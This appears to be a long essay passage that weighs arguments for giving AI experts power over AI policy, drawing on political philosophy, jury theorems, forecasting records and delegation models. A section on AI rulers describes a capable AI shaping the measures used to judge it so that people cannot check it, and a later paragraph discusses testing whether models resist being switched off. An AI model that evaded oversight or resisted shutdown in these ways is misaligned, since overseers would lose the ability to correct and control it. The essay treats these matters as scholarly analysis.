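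This fits some AI decisions well. The company with the hacking model already has reasons not to help criminals shut down hospitals. But its launch date, its impatient investors and its team's year of work on the model make it a poor judge of its own product. Suppose a board of security experts has tested models from every company, and its verdicts have usually been right. If the company would avoid more harm by obeying the board than by trusting itself, then the board may tell it to hold the model back. The company doesn't have to understand the board's reasoning, but on the reading in Rost (2026), *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, it must be able to check the board's track record.

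But authority of this kind varies by person and subject. Raz himself observed that an expert pharmacologist may not be under the government's authority on drug safety, because she would do no better by obeying it. The same would be true of an AI company whose testers were better than the board's. This is awkward because the companies with the best testers are also likely to have the most dangerous models.

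Raz's theory can avoid the problem, because authorities can also help people to coordinate. A company that would wait if its rivals waited too may do better under a common rule, however good its testers are. But in that case the board is useful because it can bind all the companies at once, and any effective government can do that, even one made up of people who don't know how to train a model.

Raz's account is also less useful when people's reasons conflict. A bank may have good reason to want the model released this month so that it can find the holes in its network, while a hospital with old software has good reason to want a delay. Experts can tell both how likely an attack is, but any directive they issue about the release date will fail to help one of them do what it already had reason to do.

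In *Authority and Expertise*, Daniel Viehoff rejects the inference from expertise to power without denying that political expertise exists or relying on Estlund's acceptability test. In his view, an expert's authority makes sense only as a remedy for some failing in the person who obeys, such as unreliable judgement, and only if obedience doesn't reintroduce much the same problem. A minister who can't interpret test results might sensibly defer to a board that can. But if he has to choose between two rival boards, and can do so only by interpreting their test results, he needs the very skill he lacks. A similar problem arises if the board is supposed to correct for the company's eagerness to release, but half its members hope to work there soon.

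### Brennan and the right to competent decisions

Brennan starts from the people who have to live with a decision. He describes three juries. The first ignores the evidence and finds the defendant guilty, the second relies on wishful thinking and bizarre conspiracy theories, and the third convicts the man for being a Muslim. Brennan thinks no government should enforce these verdicts, even if the defendants happen to be guilty. He compares such juries to a physician who prescribes whichever drug the letters spell when a witch doctor throws alphabet soup onto burning fat, and who acts wrongly even if the drug works.

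Brennan derives what he calls the competence principle from cases like these. Under this principle, it is unjust to take away people's lives, liberty or property by force, or to significantly alter their prospects, on the basis of a decision by incompetent or morally unreasonable people. The same applies when competent people decide incompetently, so a jury with an excellent record can't expect a defendant to accept a careless verdict. Brennan extends the principle to police officers, judges, central bankers and politicians, and to voters, because they choose the people who hold the other kinds of power.

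If a minister blocks the hacking model after watching a frightening film, without opening the test report, the company loses a great deal of money and the banks lose a tool that would have helped them patch their networks. On Brennan's principle, both have a legitimate complaint, even if blocking the model was a good idea. The principle protects the hospitals less clearly if the company carelessly releases the model, because selling a product doesn't force anyone to do anything. Brennan partly bases the principle on a duty not to expose people to undue risk, and that duty would cover the company. But the principle as he words it restrains governments that want to block models more than companies that want to release them.

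It also doesn't put experts in charge. Brennan thinks that incompetence disqualifies people from holding power, but he denies that his argument needs the further claim that expertise entitles them to it. A minister who read the test report, heard from the company and the hospitals, and understood what they disagreed about could make a competent decision without being an AI expert. An AI expert could fail the same standard, much as the second jury did, if she dismissed the hospitals' warnings because she was sure that technology always works out for the best.

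A legislature could satisfy the principle by giving narrow technical decisions to a qualified agency, which is close to the limited epistocracy that the philosopher Anne Jeffrey defends. Brennan would go further and restrict the vote to people who can show they are competent, perhaps by passing an exam in basic social science and facts about the candidates. An AI researcher who passed would have the same power as anyone else who passed.

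Brennan accepts for the sake of argument that the exam would fail Estlund's acceptability test, since reasonable people would disagree about what should be in the exam. He replies that voting ages fail the test too. Some seventeen-year-olds would vote more sensibly than some adults, yet few people regard their exclusion as a terrible injustice, and he thinks a good exam would be about as unjust. He thinks universal suffrage resembles enforcing the verdicts of incompetent juries, which is much worse.

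The comparison with voting ages is weaker than it looks, because young people get the vote once they are old enough, whereas an exam could exclude some people for life. Brennan points out that they could study and try again, but people don't all have the same time and schooling. He also admits that he doesn't know whether exams would improve government. The party in power might rig them, and he suggests a trial in one fairly honest state, such as New Hampshire. So the part of his argument that applies most directly to AI is the demand for competent decisions, which a government can meet without taking away anyone's vote.

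### Dahl's case against guardians

The political scientist Robert Dahl used the word guardianship for rule by a small group with supposedly superior knowledge and virtue. Dahl (1985), in *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture drawn from his book on nuclear weapons, asks whether such a group should control them. He chose the subject because few others were as complicated and none had such enormous consequences, so it ought to have been the guardians' best case. (He gave the lecture in Santiago under Pinochet, so his audience already had some experience of self-appointed guardians.)

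Dahl begins with moral competence. Suppose Soviet missiles have destroyed American cities. Should the United States destroy Soviet cities in return, when it is too late to save anyone? A missile expert knows what the missiles would do, but Dahl sees no reason to think the expert knows the answer, and suspects that years of working on missiles might even dull the expert's moral sense.

A defender of guardianship will want to train people in both ethics and missiles, but Dahl answers that no single science covers everything a ruler needs to know. He proposes that anyone who claims to have mastered such a science explain their policies in a dozen different fields and have specialists in each field examine the answers.

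He adds that experts make mistakes in their own fields, sometimes by ignoring common sense. American planners put several independently aimed warheads on each missile. Critics correctly predicted that the Soviets would do the same and that arms control would become harder. As late as 1982, the warning centre of North American air defence had no reliable emergency power supply.

Experts who know the facts may still be no better than other people at weighing risks. Dahl borrows an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which a disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme would save 200 of them. Another has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people pick the first programme, but when researchers describe the same choice in different words, most pick the second. Sophisticated respondents switch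 as often as naive ones. A board faces the same kind of choice when it must weigh the certainty of a few break-ins against a slight chance of a catastrophic one, and it can't settle that choice just by knowing how the model works.

Dahl also questions the guardians' incentives, citing Lord Acton's remark that power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely. He worries mainly that the people would give up their power to the guardians permanently, or "alienate" it, and could get it back only by revolution. He is less worried about officials abusing powers that a legislature has lent them, which happens in every democracy.

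Dahl's last objection is that no one has found a satisfactory way to choose the guardians, train them or dismiss the bad ones. Brian Kogelmann's *Finding the Epistocrats* (2022) makes a related argument about voters, concluding that epistocracy can't work because there is no way to identify the politically competent. Dahl thinks caution is reason enough to choose democracy in any case, because an imperfect democracy is a misfortune for its people while imperfect authoritarian rule is an abomination.

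These arguments are compatible with a board that can block the hacking model under a statute, as long as legislators can overrule or abolish the board. Dahl's objection would apply to a council of AI scientists that no outsider could remove.

Shaveko (2024), in *Демократия и содержательная справедливость* (Democracy and Substantive Justice), criticises all three parts of this case, mostly the version in Dahl's later book *Democracy and Its Critics*. Shaveko argues that if there are moral truths that people can discover, some people are probably better at discovering them, and philosophers who spend their lives on moral questions are likely to have thought harder about them than most voters. Shaveko also thinks Acton's remark shows only that somebody must control the rulers, not that the public must. Different parts of the elite could check one another. Voters have selfish interests too. In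 an example from the legal theorist Carlos Nino, the other residents of a block of flats vote to make the ground-floor resident pay for the lift.

As for who picks the guardians, Shaveko notes that physicists already decide who counts as a physicist, and that doctors get their licences without a popular vote. Finding the wisest 0.1% of people may be impossible, but it should be possible to find the least capable 10% or 20% and keep them out of politics.

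Shaveko is right that Acton's remark doesn't directly justify democracy, and courts and rival agencies are often better than voters at catching a particular abuse. But elites can protect one another, and Shaveko concedes that separating their powers doesn't guarantee that they won't all conspire. The example of doctors supports Dahl's argument more than it weakens it. Doctors decide who is fit to practise medicine, but under laws that a legislature can change, and a patient can usually refuse treatment. Physicists can certify that someone knows physics, but that doesn't show that she should govern physicists, let alone everyone else. A rule that excludes the least capable gives power to the large majority who remain, so even if it worked, it would not put a few AI scientists in charge.

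### When the one who knows best is a machine

If superior knowledge did give a right to rule, AI experts might not hold it for long, because they are trying to build systems that know more than they do. Once an AI system made better decisions about AI policy than its builders, it would have a better claim to rule, and by their own argument they would have to step aside.

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), a guest post in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, argues that it is very important to hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs once they are aligned, coherent and well tested. It argues that these AIs should consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result, which would be much better than locking in people's current values. Such an AI might meet Dahl's demand for rulers with moral as well as technical understanding. (Whether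 experts or the public should choose its initial values is a separate dispute.) But the more its values change after the handover, the less earlier tests will reveal about how it will behave.

An AI ruler would escape some objections to human guardians. It could pass Dahl's test in a dozen fields, and it might have no relatives to promote or shares to protect. In *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* (2025), the philosopher Sean Donahue considers an AI that is more likely to decide correctly than any person or group, and argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to it.

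Rost is less willing to dismiss those objections. Raz's theory looks like the most promising way to justify an AI's authority, because it requires people only to check the AI's results, not to understand its reasoning. But Rost argues that people may lose the ability to check those results. A very capable AI would change the world so much that nobody could tell how things would have gone without it. It could also predict and shape the measures people used to judge it. Legislators can see whether a central bank has met its inflation target and can replace its governor, but they might have to ask a far more capable AI whether it was doing well.

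Rost also draws on the political theorist Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree if someone has uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even if that power is never used. Under that definition, even a perfectly kind AI ruler dominates its subjects. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, consider a much more limited role for AI, as a tool for summarising what a population thinks. They welcome such tools as a way for people to examine their own views and find common ground. But they warn against using them to make binding decisions, and against relying on them so heavily that people mistake a summary for the public's own judgement. In Dahl's terms, a public that came to rely on the tools in this way could alienate its power without ever having decided to.

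All these worries would shrink if the AI were reliably good and people could always switch it off. Donahue means his own objection to apply even then, and to human epistocracies too. He argues that no form of epistocracy gives a people, as opposed to the individuals in it, an adequate opportunity to develop a record of meaningful moral achievement. The abolition of slavery illustrates this. Where citizens campaigned for decades until their legislature abolished it, their country did something admirable, however late. If a wise machine had ordered abolition on the first day, the slaves would have been free much sooner, but abolition would not have been the country's own achievement.

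Put like that, the objection has an obvious weakness, because the slaves would have been free much sooner. It would be grotesque to ask them to wait so that their neighbours could improve morally. Estlund made the same point in 1993 about the argument that democracy is justified because taking part in politics makes people better citizens. If authoritarian rule could prevent many atrocities, he wrote, even considerable benefits to people's characters would hardly outweigh that. Many self-governing peoples have also built up records of moral failure.

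An AI ruler could also try to accommodate Donahue. If collective achievement is valuable, an AI that knows what is valuable will know this too and leave some important decisions to the public. For example, it might let citizens decide how to compensate the victims of a cyberattack, while it decides which models are too dangerous to release. Donahue could reply that citizens would be making only the decisions the AI thought they could be trusted with, like children whose parents let them make small choices. That reply has some force, but it depends as much on Pettit's concern about who controls the arrangement as on the value of achievement.

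Donahue's objection is more convincing as a reason not to give up self-government for a small improvement. If an AI would get release decisions right 96% of the time and a well-advised legislature 95% of the time, a people could reasonably prefer to make the decisions itself, learn from the mistakes, and take the credit or the blame. That preference would not be reasonable if the legislature's errors were likely to kill a million people. The objection is also weaker against delegating some decisions than against handing over rule entirely. A country that passes a sensible law, sets up a competent body to test models, and corrects that body when it goes wrong has achieved something collectively, even if most of its citizens never read a test report and an AI wrote most of the reports.

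## Do AI experts judge better, and can outsiders tell?

The argument for expert power assumes that AI experts judge AI policy better than other people do, and that other people can tell who the experts are. A small group of good judges can be wrong more often than a large group of mediocre ones, so the first assumption could be false even though it sounds almost true by definition.

### Many mediocre judges against a few good ones

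In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet proved a theorem about groups that vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. His jury theorem assumes that every member is more likely than not to pick the correct answer, and that members err independently, so one person's mistake doesn't make anyone else's more likely. Under those assumptions, the majority is right more often than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

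For an odd number n of people who are each right with probability p, the chance that the majority is right is the sum of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k) for every k from (n + 1)/2 to n, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of n. If five security experts are each right 80% of the time about whether a model can break into a given network, all five are right about 33% of the time, exactly four 41% and exactly three 20%, so the majority is right about 94% of the time. In a crowd of 101 people who are each right only 60% of the time, the majority is right more often, about 98% of the time.

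The theorem also works in reverse. If 101 people are each right 45% of the time, their majority is right about 16% of the time, and adding more people like them lowers that figure further. Anyone who thinks the public is even mildly biased about AI should therefore expect a vote to magnify the bias.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Voters hear the same news, and AI researchers run the same tests, read the same papers and often come from the same few companies. To see how much this matters, suppose that on some questions everyone in a group copies one source, which is right exactly as often as each of them would have been alone. On all other questions they judge independently. The groups then reach a correct majority this often:

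| Group | Nobody copies | Everyone copies on half the questions | Everyone copies on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 people, each right 60% of the time | 98% | 79% | 60% |
| 5 experts, each right 80% of the time | 94% | 87% | 80% |
| 101 people, each right 45% of the time | 16% | 30% | 45% |

The better crowd loses its lead over the experts once people copy on about one question in six. The experts suffer less because each of them is good alone, but if they copy on every question, four of the five add nothing. (Copying actually helps the worst crowd, whose separate mistakes no longer pile up.)

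The theorem can therefore support either the experts or the public, depending on the numbers used. Nobody knows how often an average voter or AI researcher is right about AI policy, and measuring this would require a list of questions whose answers are already known. It is possible to draw up such a list about whether models broke into networks, but much harder to draw one up about whether governments should have allowed the models' release.

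Another argument for large groups relies on the variety of their ideas. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Scott Page simulated a search for the highest number on a circle of 2,000 random numbers between 0 and 100. Each solver had three step lengths, say 3, 7 and 11, and moved forward by one of them whenever that led to a higher number. Team members took turns, each starting where the last one got stuck. Teams of the ten best solvers averaged about 92.6, and teams of ten randomly chosen solvers about 94.5. The best solvers tended to have similar step lengths, so they got stuck in the same places. The political theorist Hélène Landemore has used this result to argue that a large, varied democratic assembly can be wiser than a small group of very clever people.

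The mathematician Abigail Thompson replied in 2014 that the theorem Hong and Page published with their simulation is close to trivial. They assume that for every answer except the best one, somebody in the pool can improve on it. A big enough random group will include all of those people and so cannot get stuck on a worse answer, while the group of the ablest may consist of copies of one solver. In 2019 Patrick Grim and colleagues found that the simulation left hardly any room for expertise, because the numbers on the circle were random and a solver who did well on one circle had little advantage on the next. When they made neighbouring numbers similar, skill carried over between circles, and teams of the best solvers could win.

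Hong and Page's model also assumes that all the solvers recognise a better answer when they see one. A bank and a hospital that disagree about when a company should release a hacking model have no shared score for comparing dates. Hong and Page's argument still supports adding a hospital administrator to a panel of security experts, since she will notice problems that all of them miss, but it gives little reason to think the panel could do without the experts.

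### How well experts have predicted AI

The best evidence about AI experts' judgement comes from forecasts, because forecasts turn out right or wrong. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared various groups' expectations with 18 months of actual progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. When they said something would happen in six months, a forecast of six to eighteen months would have been fairly accurate.

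Some of the misses that Todd reports were very large:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who was more bullish than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
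| AI solves a major open maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024) | September 2026 |

The researchers in the last row had all published at top AI conferences, and they were wrong by nearly three decades about their own field.

Todd was scoring forecasts that included his own, and he chose which ones to discuss. A different selection makes forecasters look more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The only large error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the forecasts were 20 percentage points too low. Company leaders also have advantages that have little to do with judgement, since they see unreleased models and decide how much to spend on the next ones.

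The Forecasting Research Institute has run a more careful comparison. Between June and October 2022 it brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and gave them incentives to forecast accurately and to persuade one another. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored their answers to 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and found that the two groups did about equally well overall. The experts did better on AI. According to Longterm Wiki, which collects the institute's results, they had given an average probability of 24.6% to the advances in AI that later happened, against 9.7% from the superforecasters. Both groups therefore thought those advances were unlikely. This measure ignores advances that people predicted but that never came, so it favors forecasters who expect more progress.

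The institute now also runs a standing panel, LEAP, on which AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. In August 2025 Todd told the panel that AI would score 23% on a hard programming test by the end of 2026. That forecast was well above the average in all three groups, but AI reached 53% a year early. The experts' edge was small compared with the error everyone shared, which is the problem in the middle column of the jury table. A vote among the three groups would not have fixed it.

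*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots on the platform Metaculus. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 they had won by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points, so adding more forecasters does not necessarily make a team more accurate.

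### What a forecasting record is worth

A good forecasting record is valuable to a government. If legislators expect models to learn to break into hospital networks in 2030, and it happens in 2027, the law meant to prevent it will come too late. AI experts have earned more trust than the public on such questions, though a legislator who listened to them should also have assumed that AI would advance faster than the experts expected.

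Choosing a policy takes more than this. A minister deciding whether to delay the hacking model needs to know how many break-ins will follow if he delays it and how many if he doesn't, but he will see only one of those outcomes. Forecasting contests mostly use questions about what will happen, because someone can check the answers later, and usually ones that resolve within months or a few years. An excellent record on such questions is little evidence that a forecaster can compare the effects of two policies, and it doesn't help the minister decide how many break-ins are acceptable.

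Accuracy about the near future may not carry over to the distant future either. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, one purpose of the 2022 tournament was to find out whether people's short-term accuracy is linked to their long-term forecasts. The median expert put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%, and months of structured debate hardly brought them closer. The experts' better record on AI progress is only a weak reason to prefer their number, because someone can be right about how fast AI will improve and wrong about whether it will cause human extinction.

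A legislature can also hire forecasters, or run bots that forecast about as well, and still make the decision itself.

### Knowing the system and knowing what people will do with it

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whose work underlies much of modern AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because within five years AI would read scans better than they did. Bolt (2026) reports in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* that Hinton now admits his predictions about jobs were wrong. An article quoted in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) found that AI had transformed the job without eliminating it. Few people knew more than Hinton about how computers learn to recognise images, but his forecast also depended on what radiologists do besides reading scans, who is liable for a missed tumour, and whether hospitals would respond to cheaper scans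 by ordering more.

Forecasters in general have found that AI's social effects come more slowly than its technical progress. Most expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right, although many of them badly underestimated the models.

Mittelsteadt, a technology policy researcher and computer scientist, thinks American officials keep confusing these two kinds of knowledge. *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy* (Mittelsteadt, 2023) describes a task force that Congress commissioned in 2020 to study a shared national pool of computing power and data for AI researchers. The task force was a response to the worry that computing had become so expensive that only big technology companies could innovate. That is a question about markets and barriers to entry, but Congress required the task force's twelve leaders to be "technical experts in artificial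 intelligence or related fields". The Biden administration later added an economist and a policy expert in supporting roles. The 104-page final report explained in detail how to run the resource but had only two paragraphs establishing the problem it was supposed to solve.

Mittelsteadt adds that market research shows computing costs are mostly not a serious barrier, so the engineers had designed a product for a problem that hardly existed. That goes too far, at least for frontier models, which no university could afford to train. He also says that the resource may be a good idea and that the task force didn't fail. But the case does show how experts can miss a gap in their own knowledge. The task force was good at designing systems, so it designed one, and nobody in charge had the training to ask whether it was needed.

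Adding an economist is a sensible remedy if economists know the answer, but the political theorist Jeffrey Friedman doubted that they usually do. In *Power Without Knowledge* (2019), he argued that anyone who wants to solve social problems through policy needs four kinds of knowledge. Moore (2021) lists them in *Architects and Engineers*: which problems are real and significant, what causes them, which actions would solve or reduce them, and what downsides those actions would have, including unintended ones.

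The last three depend on predicting behaviour, since a policy works only by getting people to act differently. People act on their beliefs, which vary in ways that an outsider can't easily discover. An economist who predicts how firms will respond to a fine assumes that the firms see the fine as she does and know their own best response. Friedman thought that most experts don't realise they need to know what people believe. He called this "radical ignorance", meaning ignorance of what one doesn't know. In his view, an economist can have a doctorate and a lifetime in public policy and still have this ignorance, and the profession may even select for it because people want confident predictions.

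Suppose a board of AI experts delays the hacking model for 30 days so that hospitals can patch their software. Even if the experts are right about what the model can do, some hospital managers will assume the government has dealt with the danger and put off the patch. Others will have no one on staff who can install it. Criminals may learn from the announcement that such attacks are now possible and try them with an older model. To predict the combined effect of these responses, the board would have to know how thousands of people will interpret the news.

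Friedman's argument counts against voters at least as much as against experts. He used the word "technocrat" for anyone who sees politics as solving problems, including ordinary citizens with no power and no special knowledge. Moore objects that this definition is so broad that a critique of technocracy becomes a critique of nearly all modern democratic politics. Friedman's remedy was to make it easier for people to leave situations that don't suit them, instead of asking governments to fix those situations. Moore answers that designing such a system would still require expert knowledge.

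The claim that behaviour is unpredictable is too strong as well. Higher cigarette taxes reduce smoking, even though smokers hold different beliefs. But economists know this because governments have raised those taxes many times and measured the results, and no government has that kind of experience with frontier models. For now, instead of relying on its predictions, the board would do better to delay one release, find out what the hospitals did, and change the rule before the next one.

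Specialists in politics don't agree on an answer either. In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* reported foreign policy experts' expectations for AI and its governance by 2035. The experts agreed that governments were failing to keep up, but they disagreed about almost everything else.

### How a novice can choose between experts

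A minister who can't assess the technical arguments still has to decide whom to believe. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), listed five kinds of evidence that a novice can use when two experts disagree:

1. The arguments that each expert gives, including how well each answers the other.
2. Whether other experts agree.
3. What people who can judge expertise say about the two, including through degrees and prizes.
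4. Each expert's interests and biases.
5. Each expert's track record.

The disagreement over whether AI will cause a catastrophe is a hard case for all five. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists well-known figures' estimates of the probability, which range from under 0.01% (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). Some of the estimates are for extinction and others are for a permanent loss of human control, but different definitions can't explain a gap that wide.

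**Arguments.** A novice can't follow every argument, but she can notice whether one side has learned the other side's arguments. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training, publications or work experience in AI. They fell into two camps, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and one that saw it as an agent people may be unable to control. Of those surveyed, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name, though it is central to the case for worrying. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. The least worried respondents knew the least about such ideas.

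That looks bad for the sceptics, and Field concludes that advocates of AI safety should start by explaining their basic concepts. But people may learn those concepts because they already find the danger plausible, in which case their familiarity doesn't show that they are right. The safety researchers in the survey were also somewhat less familiar than the others with standard machine-learning concepts. Participants in the 2022 tournament barely changed their views, even though they had months to hear each other's arguments and an incentive to be accurate, so a minister who hears both sides for an afternoon is unlikely to resolve the disagreement.

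**Agreement.** Goldman warned against just counting how many experts agree. A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if she is more likely to agree with the first when he is right than when he is wrong, so followers who would agree with a guru whatever he said add no evidence, however many there are. This is Condorcet's independence assumption again. In Field's survey, safety researchers strongly rejected the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks, scoring it 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, while industry researchers and engineers gave it 3.57. But safety researchers made up only 9% of the sample, and most of them came through a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, so their agreement may be worth little more than a few independent opinions.

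The count also depends on who is asked. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues carried out the largest survey in October 2023, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. One question asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put much the same question to an audience before a talk at Harvard, and the median answer was about 50%. Only 10% of the people Field contacted replied, so his sample could be unusual too.

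AI experts agree more about what to do than about how likely a catastrophe is. In Field's survey, 77% said that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though 43% also thought that people overstate them. In a November 2026 survey, reported in Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026), more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier development.

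**Credentials.** Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for the same body of work. Yet Hinton puts the risk at 10–20% and Bengio at 20%, both at least a thousand times LeCun's figure. A novice therefore can't use the award to decide which of them to believe.

**Interests.** In September 2026, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society wrote to its president that the speed of AI development was very worrying. *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (Green 2026) presented them as people who could see this independently, in answer to the suspicion that such warnings are company hype. The mathematician Terence Tao supported the letter but was not eligible to sign because he had worked with the AI industry. Excluding people who have worked with the industry makes the signatures more valuable to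 a novice. Mathematicians can judge how fast AI is improving at mathematics, but whether that improvement endangers lives is outside their field.

The motives of AI companies' employees are harder to judge. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 of them asked the American government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, warning that the research could advance faster than people's ability to control the results. Asking for the power to slow their own industry seems to go against their financial interests, unless the warning also advertises how powerful their products are.

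Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence. A novice can't check an astronomer's calculations, but can check whether a predicted eclipse happens. Nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction, so a novice has to use records on related questions. These records weaken the sceptics' argument that advanced AI is too far away to matter now. In Field's survey, 42% of respondents agreed that AI better than the best human scientists was too far away to be worth worrying about, but the forecasts Todd scored suggest that researchers who rely on long timelines have been making a serious mistake. Other sceptical arguments, such as that people could always turn a dangerous system off, don't depend on the timeline and have held up better.

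Some warnings are too vague to count towards an expert's track record. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". If nothing happens for five years, Christiano may still have been right, since most meaningful risks don't come true. LeCun's very low estimate is also hard to test, because five uneventful years would fit an estimate of 20% just as well.

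A minister could still ask both camps for a prediction that outsiders can check, like the prediction of an eclipse. One camp believes that advanced systems will develop a drive to preserve themselves, and the other believes they will remain tools without goals of their own. Before the next frontier model is tested, each camp could write down how often it expects the model to resist being switched off, and under what conditions. The minister could then see which camp came closer without understanding how the model works. The camps would probably argue about whether the test was realistic, but after several rounds the minister would at least know which one kept having to explain away the results.

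## What happens when experts want something different from the public

A minister who has found experts with good judgement still needs to know what they want, because the argument for giving experts power assumes that they would use it for the common good. Economists have worked out what a legislature should do if the experts' goals are slightly different.

### Advice, a free hand and a cap

Suppose a legislature has to decide how widely a company may release the hacking model, on a scale from 0 (nobody outside the company gets it) to 1 (anyone can use it straight away). The best policy for the public is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale. An expert knows where it is, but the legislature doesn't. The expert always wants a release that is wider than the best one by a fixed amount, b, which everyone knows. If the best policy is 0.5 and b is 0.1, she wants 0.6. The public's loss is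 the square of the distance between the actual policy and the best one, so a mistake of 0.2 is four times as bad as a mistake of 0.1. The expert's loss is the square of the distance between the actual policy and the one she wants.

A legislature that ignored her would choose 0.5 and lose 1/12, or about 0.083, on average.

The legislature could instead ask for the expert's advice and keep the decision. If it believed whatever she said, she would report 0.6 when the truth was 0.5. The legislature knows this and would subtract 0.1, so she would add more, and no exact figure would be credible. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that she can credibly give only vague advice, by saying which of several ranges contains the truth. When b is 0.1, she can say "low" (below 0.3) or "high" (above 0.3), and the legislature responds with the middle of that range, 0.15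 or 0.65. If the truth is exactly 0.3, she wants 0.4, which is equally far from both responses. She therefore prefers "low" when the truth is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above, so she has no reason to lie. The truth falls in a range of width w with probability w, and the average loss within that range is w²/12, so the expected loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031.

When b is 0.3, she can't credibly say anything. Under the formulas in *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026), each range must be 4b wider than the one below it. Here that is 1.2, which is more than the whole scale, so the legislature chooses 0.5 again.

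If the expert is free to decide, she always overshoots by b, so the loss is b², which is 0.01 when b is 0.1 and 0.09 when b is 0.3.

Finally, the legislature could let her decide but forbid anything above 1 − b. When b is 0.1, the cap is 0.9. If the truth is below 0.8, she chooses her favourite policy and the public loses b². Above 0.8 she chooses 0.9, which is at most 0.1 too high or too low, and the average loss falls to b²/3. In general, the expected loss is (1 − 2b) × b² + 2b × b²/3, or b² − 4b³/3.

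| Arrangement | Expected loss, b = 0.1 | Expected loss, b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature ignores the expert | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Expert advises | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| Expert decides freely | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Expert decides, with a cap at 1 − b | 0.009 | 0.054 |

Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, proved that no binding rule does better than this cap for any b up to 0.5, even a rule that uses lotteries. Their formula for the public's welfare gives the same losses as those above. They also considered a neutral go-between who hears the expert and can only make recommendations. By deliberately garbling some of what she reports, he can reduce the losses to 0.030 and 0.070, which is still much worse than the cap. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, trace the delegation problem to Bengt Holmström's 1977 work, and Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki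 Shibano extended it in 1991. The cap should be set at the policy the public would want if it knew only that the expert had hit the cap. When b is 0.3, she hits it whenever the truth is between 0.4 and 1, so the cap is 0.7, the middle of that range.

So a limited mandate can beat both advice and a free hand, but the reason depends on b. When b is small, nearly all of the gain comes from letting the expert decide at all, and the cap adds little. When b is 0.3, a free hand is worse than ignoring her, and only the cap makes her knowledge useful. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found more generally that a free hand beats advice unless the conflict of interest is large relative to the uncertainty. In this example, a free hand stops beating advice when b reaches about 0.29.

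The cap works only if the legislature keeps its word. When the expert chooses 0.6, everyone can work out that the truth is 0.5, and the legislature will be tempted to correct her. If she expects a correction, her choice is just advice again, and she will be as vague as before. In *Lecture 4*, an MIT lecture on game theory, Wolitzky (2024) says that this ability to commit separates delegation from advice. Dessein found that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. This counts against letting legislators overrule experts, but a legislature can still change or abolish a mandate for future releases without reopening each decision it dislikes.

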